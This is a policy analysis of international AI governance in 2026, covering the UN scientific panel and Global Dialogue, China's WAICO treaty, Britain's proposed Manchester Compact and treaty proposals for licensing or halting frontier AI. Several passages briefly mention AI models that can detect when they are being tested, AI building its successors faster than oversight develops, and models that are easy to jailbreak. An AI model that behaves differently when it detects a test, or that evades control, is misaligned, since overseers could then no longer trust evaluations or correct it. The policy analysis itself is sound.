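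The group sorts research into four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. It added the fourth as a separate area because a growing number of accidents and cases of misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it.

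The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, as well as from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office. Chinese researchers therefore had a say in this agenda, which they do not have in the Network's research on evaluation. The contributors argue that rivals can share much of this work with little harm to their own interests, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety.

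That argument is convincing for test methods and incident reports, but less convincing for research that would also make a company's models more useful. The Consensus commits nobody to fund the research, and people who thought the whole agenda was mistaken were unlikely to attend the meeting in Singapore.

### The first Global Dialogue

Resolution 79/325 also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the Panel presents its annual report. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026)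 gives lower figures of 2,200 participants and over 100 countries, which come from remarks the co-chairs made straight after the event.

Tanner and colleagues write that in consultations before the dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means helping countries obtain the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. Guterres included both in his four priorities, which were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings.

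The co-chairs' summary records four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects, so governments must weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills decide which countries can benefit from AI, and closing them needs investment.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights throughout a system's life, especially those of children.
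- Nobody can govern AI alone, and existing initiatives need more "coherence and complementarity".

None of the four areas concerns loss of control or dangerous capabilities, though "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was one of the meeting's four themes and the Panel had just presented its warnings. The governments' own ranking probably explains this, since a country with few data centres and no AI developer has more use for computing power than for a statement on loss of control.

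The summary is not binding, because it is the co-chairs' own account of the discussion. Governments did not negotiate it, vote on it or sign it, so a delegation that disagreed with it would not need to register an objection. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and gave it no power to adopt rules.

The United States opposes the arrangement but took part in it. Before the vote in February, its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on its core missions, such as peace and security. Many other countries sent ministers to Geneva, while the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from the White House science office. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

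The American government also seems to have stopped backing the Safety Report. A Department of Commerce official was among the governments' nominees for the earlier versions, but the United States is not among the 29 countries listed in the 2026 edition. The word "including" precedes that list, so it may be incomplete, though the Singapore Consensus also gives 29 as the number of governments backing the report. American scientists and companies still contribute heavily to both assessments. China has endorsed both, and asked the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue".

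The second session, in New York in May 2027, could go slightly further. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted in 2024. The common understandings would not be binding either, but because governments would have to agree on them, they would be a clearer record of what governments accept than a co-chairs' summary.

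The General Assembly may decide the future of both bodies during that review, in the session that opens in September 2027. The resolution names venues for only two Dialogues, but the Panel members' terms last until February 2029, so the Panel could have a report but no forum in which to present it.

### Do two assessments reinforce each other?

The best argument for having two assessments is that they can persuade different governments. Most UN members had no part in commissioning the Safety Report, and some may distrust a project that Britain runs, but all UN members could vote on the Panel's membership. Other governments may trust the Safety Report more because of its outside review. When both groups warn that tests are unreliable, a government will find it harder to dismiss the warning as the view of one faction.

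However, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two groups had worked separately. They have people in common, and the Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the point that public assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

Governments also have some room to quote selectively. Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma", a term the Panel takes from the Safety Report. The Safety Report says that governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. The Panel's version mostly stresses the danger of waiting, and Guterres's message at its launch was "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. A government that opposes regulation could quote the Safety Report on the risk of acting too early, and one that favours regulation could quote the Panel.

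The differences are sharper on biological weapons. In July 2026 the Singapore group wrote that a major attack using AI "may be possible within months or years", while the UN Panel wrote that AI was lowering the expertise needed but that the extent of the risk remained "poorly understood". The statements are compatible, since a poorly understood danger may also be close. But they would give different impressions to a health minister deciding whether to pay for stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders, even though Bengio helped to lead both groups.

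A useful comparison is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. It produces the only official global assessment of climate science, so a government that dislikes its findings cannot turn to a rival one. Governments also approve the summary of each report line by line. They sometimes weaken it, as in Berlin in 2014, when delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. But they then find it awkward to reject a text they have approved.

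Governments do not always support a scientific report after approving it. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" an IPCC report on 1.5 degrees of warming, although the IPCC's member governments had approved the report's summary two months earlier.

Neither AI assessment includes such a step. The UN Panel could therefore publish within four months of its first meeting, whereas a full IPCC assessment usually takes more than five years. That speed matters because AI use is growing quickly. The Safety Report put the number of weekly users at 700 million or more in February 2026, and the Panel put it at over a billion in July. But skipping the step also means that no government has accepted any part of either text. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, had the further advantage that governments needed it for a climate treaty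 they were about to negotiate. The Global Dialogue is not negotiating anything comparable.

For now, governments seem more likely to ignore both assessments than to use one against the other. The Geneva summary left out the Panel's most serious warning, and nobody needed a rival report to justify the omission. Selective quotation would become a bigger problem if governments began negotiating rules, because each side would then want scientific support. The two groups could prepare by publishing a short joint list of where their findings differ and why. *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (United Nations Foundation, 2026) reports that diplomats and UN officials who met in New York in February 2026 similarly advised that scientific panels should make disagreements explicit and explain the assumptions behind them.

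## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the Global Dialogue ended in Geneva, 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is a Chinese project largely devoted to capacity-building, and it will have its headquarters in Shanghai. By early November 2026 it had 38 founding members, but only China had approved the treaty, which needs three ratifications to enter into force.

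### From an initiative to a treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding text that President Xi Jinping presented in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, highlights two of the initiative's principles: respect for national sovereignty in how countries use AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN. In the initiative, the Chinese government also called for a testing system based on risk levels, wanted AI to stay under human control, and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

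Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Almost a year passed before any country formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The 29 countries signed the treaty together on 16 July 2026.

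UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This fits WAICO's aims, but the Initiative had supported talks about an institution within the UN, and WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system. Guterres's presence therefore gave WAICO some legitimacy without giving the UN any say in how it works.

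The Xinhua headline is defensible too. The Global Partnership on AI is six years older, but it has no founding treaty of its own.

### What the treaty provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. It gives WAICO four aims:

- to develop AI that puts people first and is available to everyone
- to expand international cooperation and create open, fair conditions for developing AI
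- to narrow the gap in access to AI technology and services
- to address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI"

WAICO may work only on civilian AI. Its main body is a Council, which holds a plenary session every year and elects a chairperson, taking geographical balance into account. A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions.

Every member has one vote in the Council (Сытник, 2026, *Интеллектуальное большинство*). At least two-thirds of the members must be present. Members first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 founding members joined and voted, a decision would need 26 votes, and China would need 12 allies to block one. If only the minimum of 26 members attended and all voted, 18 votes would be enough.

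The rules could produce odd results at first, because the treaty enters into force after only three ratifications. In a Council of three, two members would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that one member could then pass a decision alone, though this could happen only if the other abstained, since two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two. A more likely problem is that the first few members could adopt the rules of procedure and set the scale of annual dues before most of the signatories had a vote. China will almost certainly be among those first members. The standing committee of its legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

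The dues will follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, with possible adjustments for a country's level of development and ability to pay. The Council may also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, provided the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore pay to train officials in Zambia if the Council approved. WAICO may also earn income from its projects.

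Any state may apply to join WAICO, and the treaty sets no criteria, but the organisation's Council must approve each application. These rules make WAICO multilateral in the stricter sense, and much easier for most countries to enter than the Council of Europe's convention. WAICO's Council may also admit other countries and intergovernmental organisations as observers. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and pay what it owes.

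### What members owe and what officials promise

Members' clearest duty is to pay annual dues. None of the aims and functions that Magliveras lists would require a government to pass a law, test a model or report an accident. Chinese officials have presented this as an advantage. A state television report, republished by 海口网 as *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), assured countries that joining would not affect their work with third parties or put "unnecessary" constraints on their development of AI.

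According to the same report, WAICO's three priorities are to build capacity in developing countries, match supply with demand, and support the UN. The table shows these priorities, along with safety, next to the treaty's provisions.

| Subject | In the treaty | In officials' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | More international cooperation on it | Staff training, joint research, exchanges on policy |
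| Supply and demand | A platform to match them among members | Industrial projects suited to each country's conditions; shared open-source software |
| United Nations | Bring global governance closer to the UN's own process | Help to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals |
| Safety | Address risks together; promote safe and trustworthy AI | Not among the three priorities |

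The most specific promise comes from China rather than WAICO. Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if every place went to the other 37 founding members, each would get about 27 a year. That could make a real difference to a small regulator but would do little for a national workforce. The pledge is not part of the treaty, so breaking it would not breach the treaty.

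WAICO could come to demand more of its members. One of its functions is to align their strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and Magliveras thinks it could produce binding principles without a further treaty. Governments that joined after hearing they would face no unnecessary constraints would probably resist such a change.

### Who has joined

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a notice from an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. That brought the total to 37. The table follows SESEC, which counts Russia as part of Asia.

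| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | China, Russia, Pakistan, Oman, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | South Africa, Lesotho, Mozambique, Zambia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal, Algeria | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
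| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

On 9 November the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The founding members will become full members only when they have ratified the treaty and it is in force.

China is the only one of the 37 with developers near the frontier, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, has not joined. Britain, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Israel had not joined by August either. Several countries that might have been natural members were also missing from the August list, including India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

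SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's people and territory. Their share of the world's population is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

### The case for joining

Xi described WAICO as a way to "answer the call of the Global South". Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Their argument is strongest for countries like Laos and Zambia, which were not at Bletchley and have no seat in the G7 or the Network. They have a voice at the UN, but its Global Dialogue has no programme for training their officials or finding them computing power.

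China also uses American policy to argue for WAICO. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, an article that sets out China's position, contrasts WAICO with American export controls on advanced chips and model weights. TNW reports that at the Geneva dialogue, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese presented their cheap, open-source models as a public good. A government that cannot be sure of future access to American models has a reason to keep another supplier.

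Members' own explanations mostly concern influence and capacity. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Six of the first 29 signatories belong to the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet countries. The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) welcomes the prospect of "balanced rules" that take account of countries still building their digital capacity. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and had been making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping to build AI capacity there.

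African and Latin American governments have said less in public about what they wanted from WAICO. The choice of signatories suggests that at least some members treat it as an economic opportunity as much as a diplomatic one. Togo sent its minister of digital transformation, Brunei its minister of transport and infocommunications, and, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs, while Pakistan and Laos sent foreign ministers.

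Joining also does not require a country to leave other groups. Kenya can stay in the Network, and Brazil and Serbia can stay in the Global Partnership on AI, so their signatures are weak evidence that they prefer Chinese rules to anyone else's.

### The critics' case

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions through which China can make its approach to governing AI seem normal. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of comments gathered by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, Caster argues that organisations shape what counts as good practice by training officials, setting standards and building networks, and that members can then promote that practice in more important forums. Caster's main fear is that respect for each country's "cyber sovereignty"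 will in practice mean accepting state control of information.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks that WAICO, on the evidence so far, is mostly a "container" for work that China already does with individual countries. She doubts that it is mainly about setting norms, and expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. But its 38 founding members are only about a fifth of the General Assembly, too few to carry a vote by themselves, and Brazil, Serbia and Iran will not always vote alike.

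The mechanism Blablová describes is plausible. A health ministry in Cameroon, for example, might use the matching platform to find a system that reads X-rays. The supplier is likely to be Chinese, since no other member has a comparable industry. Chinese engineers would install the system, train the staff and bring their own tests. When the ministry later wrote rules for medical AI, its staff would already know those tests and could adopt them without any resolution from the organization in Shanghai.

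Equal votes in the Council offer little protection against this kind of influence. Сытник, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, argues that most states take part in discussing the rules while a minority controls the models, computing power, data and standards. The criticism carries some weight because Russia is a founding member and friendly to China.

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the same CEIAS collection that China wants downloadable models to become the world's default, but that companies cannot charge much for models anyone can copy. If she is right, Chinese developers have good reason to look for paid work installing and running these models in other countries, and WAICO's platform could help them find it.

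None of this has happened through WAICO yet, because it has no members in the legal sense and no projects of its own. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be genuine pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Two early signs will be whether the platform lists suppliers from outside China and whether people from other member countries run much of the Secretariat.

### Its place in AI safety

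WAICO's founders made safety one of its four aims but gave it no function specifically for model testing, severe risks or incidents. The Chinese government had proposed more on testing in 2023.

Blablová finds that Chinese officials describe safety in WAICO largely as distributing AI to countries that lack it. Wider access would address a real injustice, but it doesn't make a model harder to misuse, and it may increase the danger where the model's safeguards are weak. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones.

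As a remedy, she suggests that WAICO encourage stricter safety testing of Chinese and other models. The treaty lets the Council create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a working group on this. Kenya would be well placed to start one because its experts took part in the Network's tests of a French and an American model in Kiswahili. Repeating the tests on the Chinese models that Kenyan and Tanzanian officials are likely to use would help both countries, and Chinese developers would have some reason to cooperate because they want the customers.

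Such a working group could use models that anyone can download. For access to unreleased models, it would depend on the Chinese government or the companies, and the treaty does not appear to require them to grant it. The treaty also does not appear to create a duty to warn other members of an accident.

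## The proposed Manchester Compact at the G20

On 30 November 2026, three years after the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city where G20 leaders will meet in 2027. The British government has not yet published a draft, but it wants the G20 to discuss outside testing and warnings of accidents, both of which WAICO's treaty seems to leave out. The G20 consists of 19 large economies, including China and the United States, plus the European Union and the African Union.

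### The letter behind the call

The day before, Burnham had received a four-page letter from the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to a transcript from committee member Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham read this passage aloud to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister.

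Like the UN Panel in July, the directors worried that AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that AI agents write code, repair research systems and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge the results. If the process needed no humans, it would be "recursive self-improvement". Progress could then outpace efforts to measure new abilities and develop safeguards, although the institute also sees reasons why progress might slow.

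A German summary of the letter, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's researchers now direct almost six eight-hour days of work by agents for each day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI leads 26% of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from the companies themselves and measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. METR's estimate that models are improving about twice as fast as before is better evidence of a speed-up.

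The directors also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Burnham also told the MPs that AI tools had apparently helped attackers force some Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before, and that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Both examples concern people misusing AI, so they do little to support the directors' warning about control.

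### Four guardrails and the duties they would need

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes each of the four proposed guardrails in a sentence or less. The table pairs each one with an example of a duty that would give it some force. Governments could write these duties differently, but they would need to decide who does what, by when, and who checks.

| Guardrail | Example of a duty | What the British proposal contains |
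|---|---|---|
| Human control | Before using a new model internally or releasing it, the developer shows outside testers that staff can notice a failure and stop the model. Its home government can halt the work until it passes. | The aim that AI "does what we want" and people can "step in"; no test, deadline or checker |
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | The developer reports a serious incident to its government within 24 hours and publishes a risk report every six months. The government warns affected countries and can inspect the developer's records. | Who reports (developers) and who should know (governments and the public); "quick" reporting, but no time limit, definition of an incident or inspection |
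| Independent checks | Twice a year, testers whom the developer did not choose examine its most capable models, including unreleased ones, and publish their findings. A regulator makes sure they get access. | Who checks ("independent experts"); no right of access, timetable or consequence if a developer fails |
| Beneficial use | Before release, the developer identifies dangerous abilities and restricts them to vetted users. A regulator audits the vetting every year. | The aim of serving science and medicine and keeping AI from "bad actors"; no vetting rule or auditor |

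The proposal therefore gives some indication of who would act, but it has no deadlines and no way to make anyone comply. That is normal at this stage, and Burnham described the guardrails as the start of a conversation.

Disclosure would be the easiest to make mandatory. The British government already has a bill that would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours and would increase fines.

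Human control is the hardest, because the institute's directors think nobody can yet prove that safety methods will work on more powerful systems. A government that applied the duty strictly might have to stop some development, while a lenient one would accept whatever tests exist, including tests that models can recognise. Burnham has not said which approach he wants. The duty would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since a model that builds its successor does so before anyone outside the company can buy it. According to ai-monitor, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform.

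Burnham told the MPs that the experts carrying out independent checks could be "potentially embedded" in AI companies. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would accept such principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but it leaves open whether a company would let an evaluator publish something damaging.

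The last guardrail could be the most divisive. Burnham wants developers to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". A company that lets anyone download a model cannot do this, so a strict version of the guardrail would restrict open models.

### The missing standards and the Miami summit

The Prime Minister's Office promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 summit in Miami. As of 5 December, the institute does not appear to have done so. The leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December, when the United States will hand the presidency to Britain. Even if the standards appear in time, other governments will have only days to study them, so serious negotiation in Miami is unlikely.

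According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on a Politico analysis, Britain's first task in the G20 is to reach agreement on technical standards for advanced AI. The four guardrails would be the starting point.

The Manchester summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Reuters reported in *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that Burnham had warned that waiting until then would be too slow. He seems to have set no earlier date, though Barker thought his timeline could "shift dramatically" in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

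### How the G20 works

The G20 has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. Its presidency passes to a different member each year, from South Africa in 2025 to the United States in 2026 and Britain in 2027. The host sets the agenda, chairs the meetings and leads the drafting. Members adopt declarations by consensus, so a single determined government can usually block a sentence. The declarations are not legally binding, and the G20 cannot make a treaty, although its members could negotiate one elsewhere. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* points out that national governments still cite the G20's wording when they act at home.

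The members have sometimes applied the consensus rule loosely. The United States stayed away from the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, and the other members adopted a declaration anyway. *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, from the South African research institute SAIIA, treats this as a sign that the consensus is fragile. Britain could try to adopt a compact in Manchester without the United States, but that would leave out the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

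The G20 has a reasonable record on AI. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, found that each presidency since China's in 2016 had built on its predecessors' work on AI. In 2019 the members endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's. Fifteen of the 19 member countries also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration; the exceptions were Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa. However, the G20's texts have mostly concerned growth and development, where governments have less to give up.

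Politico compares Burnham's plan with the work of Gordon Brown, who hosted the G20 in London in 2009 after the financial crisis. Leaders there founded the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules and reviews how members apply them, although it has no legal power over them. A similar board could be set up without a treaty to review how countries apply the Manchester Compact. But the leaders in 2009 met a few months after banks had collapsed, and all had financial regulators to carry out what they agreed. Few G20 governments have similar regulators for frontier AI.

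### What the United States and China might accept

Before G20 ministers met in North Carolina on 1 and 2 September, a White House official said the United States would urge members not to build any new institutions for governing AI, which would include such a board. The Next Web sets out the best case for this position, which is that a body founded now would be designed around a technology that nobody understands well and would be slow to correct. The argument is strong against detailed technical rules, which go out of date quickly, but weaker against a duty to report accidents, which would probably still make sense in ten years.

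The ministers largely agreed with the Americans. The whole G20, including China and Russia, backed the resulting framework, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The framework favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, though TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that major differences over oversight and safety remained. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) lists Britain among the participants, so Burnham's government had accepted a light-touch text less than three months before it called for guardrails.

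The two positions are compatible if national bodies implement the guardrails. American agencies could check American developers and Chinese agencies could check Chinese ones, without a new institution. But each government would then be judging companies it wants to succeed, and the other governments would have to trust its findings.

Some of this already exists. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. The order rejects compulsory licensing and requires agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. In China, the Shanghai AI Lab's safety framework requires tests for extremely dangerous abilities before release.

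Trump might accept a compact built on voluntary checks like these. He has acknowledged some of the risks and talked about "guardrails", a word Burnham deliberately borrowed. But he has also called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

The Chinese government does not seem to have taken a public position on the compact. China could easily support the first guardrail, since Xi also wants AI to stay under human control. It would probably want the text to include help for developing countries, and it has little reason to let foreign experts into Chinese laboratories. It might also see the rule about "good actors" as an attack on the downloadable models that attract foreign users to Chinese companies. China would have allies on that point because four other G20 countries (Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South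 Africa) are founding members of WAICO.

### A smaller group of willing countries

If the whole G20 cannot agree, Britain could start with fewer countries. According to Enikos, Politico's analysis describes an effort to unite rich countries around shared standards in a "coalition of the willing". *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argued in October that "middle powers" (influential countries other than the superpowers) increasingly see the need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them.

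In December the same think tank put more emphasis on involving the superpowers. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argued that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the United States and China on board.

The better approach depends on the guardrail. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the EU could agree on how to report incidents and refuse to buy models that independent experts had not tested. Developers want those customers, so this would give the group some influence. But the group could not inspect a model that OpenAI uses only inside its own offices in California, which is where the danger described in the institute's letter would arise. Krasodomski's condition is therefore hard to avoid for guardrails against loss of control.

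There are good reasons to doubt that a big summit will produce much. Chatham House (2026) called the New Delhi summit in February "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" and advised developing solutions in smaller settings before using major gatherings to scale them up. On this advice, a small group would need a draft well before November 2027. France tried something similar during its 2026 G7 presidency, when it brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into discussions that covered incident sharing, as Tanner and colleagues report. More basically, The Next Web questions whether any member will spend diplomatic capital on a sentence the United States has said it will not accept.

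### Britain's offer to other countries, and its own law

Burnham also offered other countries the "capabilities and expertise" of the AI Security Institute. Brazil's government, for instance, might ask the institute to test a model before using it in hospitals. This is the most practical part of the announcement, because it needs no consensus. The UK government has not said who may apply, who would pay or whether the institute could share what it finds.

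That last question matters because developers can withhold unreleased models from the institute. When Anthropic did so, Burnham faced questions in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute could still teach other governments how to test models, and could examine any model already public. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

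A British law could give the institute a right of access, at least to models that companies build or sell in Britain. The government has decided to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called in September for an AI bill. The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models.

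The case for waiting is that most of those companies are American, and a strict British law might lead them to release models later in Britain or provoke another trade dispute with Washington. But other governments may reasonably ask why they should accept duties that Britain has not imposed on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. A domestic bill would also give negotiators a text to argue about. If ministers wait for the Manchester summit before introducing one, it will probably not become law before 2028.

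## Proposals for a binding agreement on frontier AI

The G20 cannot make a treaty, so a binding agreement on frontier AI would have to come from elsewhere. Researchers and campaigners have worked out several proposals, but they disagree about whether governments should license the training of the most capable models or stop it, and about whether China should be a founding member.

### An agency and a treaty on chips

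*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two arrangements modelled on nuclear diplomacy. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier AI, check that members met them, and help members obtain skills and computing power, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets standards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. A Secure Chips Agreement would follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries may export nuclear material only to buyers that accept IAEA safeguards. Its members would stop selling large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not satisfied the International AI Agency.

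Governments would license large training runs. The usual measure of a run's size is FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which also appeared in a 2023 American executive order. A company planning a bigger run would notify its government and submit a risk assessment, and might eventually have to wait for permission.

Controls on the most advanced AI chips would make the scheme enforceable because few companies make these chips and they go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile enough to stay competitive. Only about one in 400,000 chips is this advanced, so the controls would not affect phones or ordinary computers.

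Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China, because of US-China rivalry, fears of espionage and Chinese objections to export controls. It would grow out of the Network and the AI summits. That path looks less promising than it did in 2024, because the summits were supposed to agree on risk thresholds that the agency could turn into standards, but governments dropped the thresholds after Seoul.

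The 10^26 threshold has also become outdated. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with less computing power than that, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Belfield's licences would not have covered those models. Belfield had warned that the plan would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power.

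### A treaty to halt development

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a treaty, drafted article by article, that would stop frontier development, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, wrote the paper.

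The United States and China would form its Executive Council, and both would have to agree to any decision. The draft sorts training runs by size:

- above 10^24 FLOP, a ban
- from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, a run only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could see all the code and data
- below 10^22 FLOP, no restrictions

A hospital group that wanted to train a model of 10^23 FLOP to read scans would therefore need both inspectors' signatures, although the treaty's technical body could make approval easier for medical work. The ban would start well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train successors to them.

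The draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, small, easily hidden computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues admit that a halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone could share that view and still prefer licensing if they thought tests would reveal a dangerous model in time. Scher and colleagues reply in the draft that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. The growing number of models that can detect when they are being tested supports this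 worry, but it does not show that the halt must last for decades.

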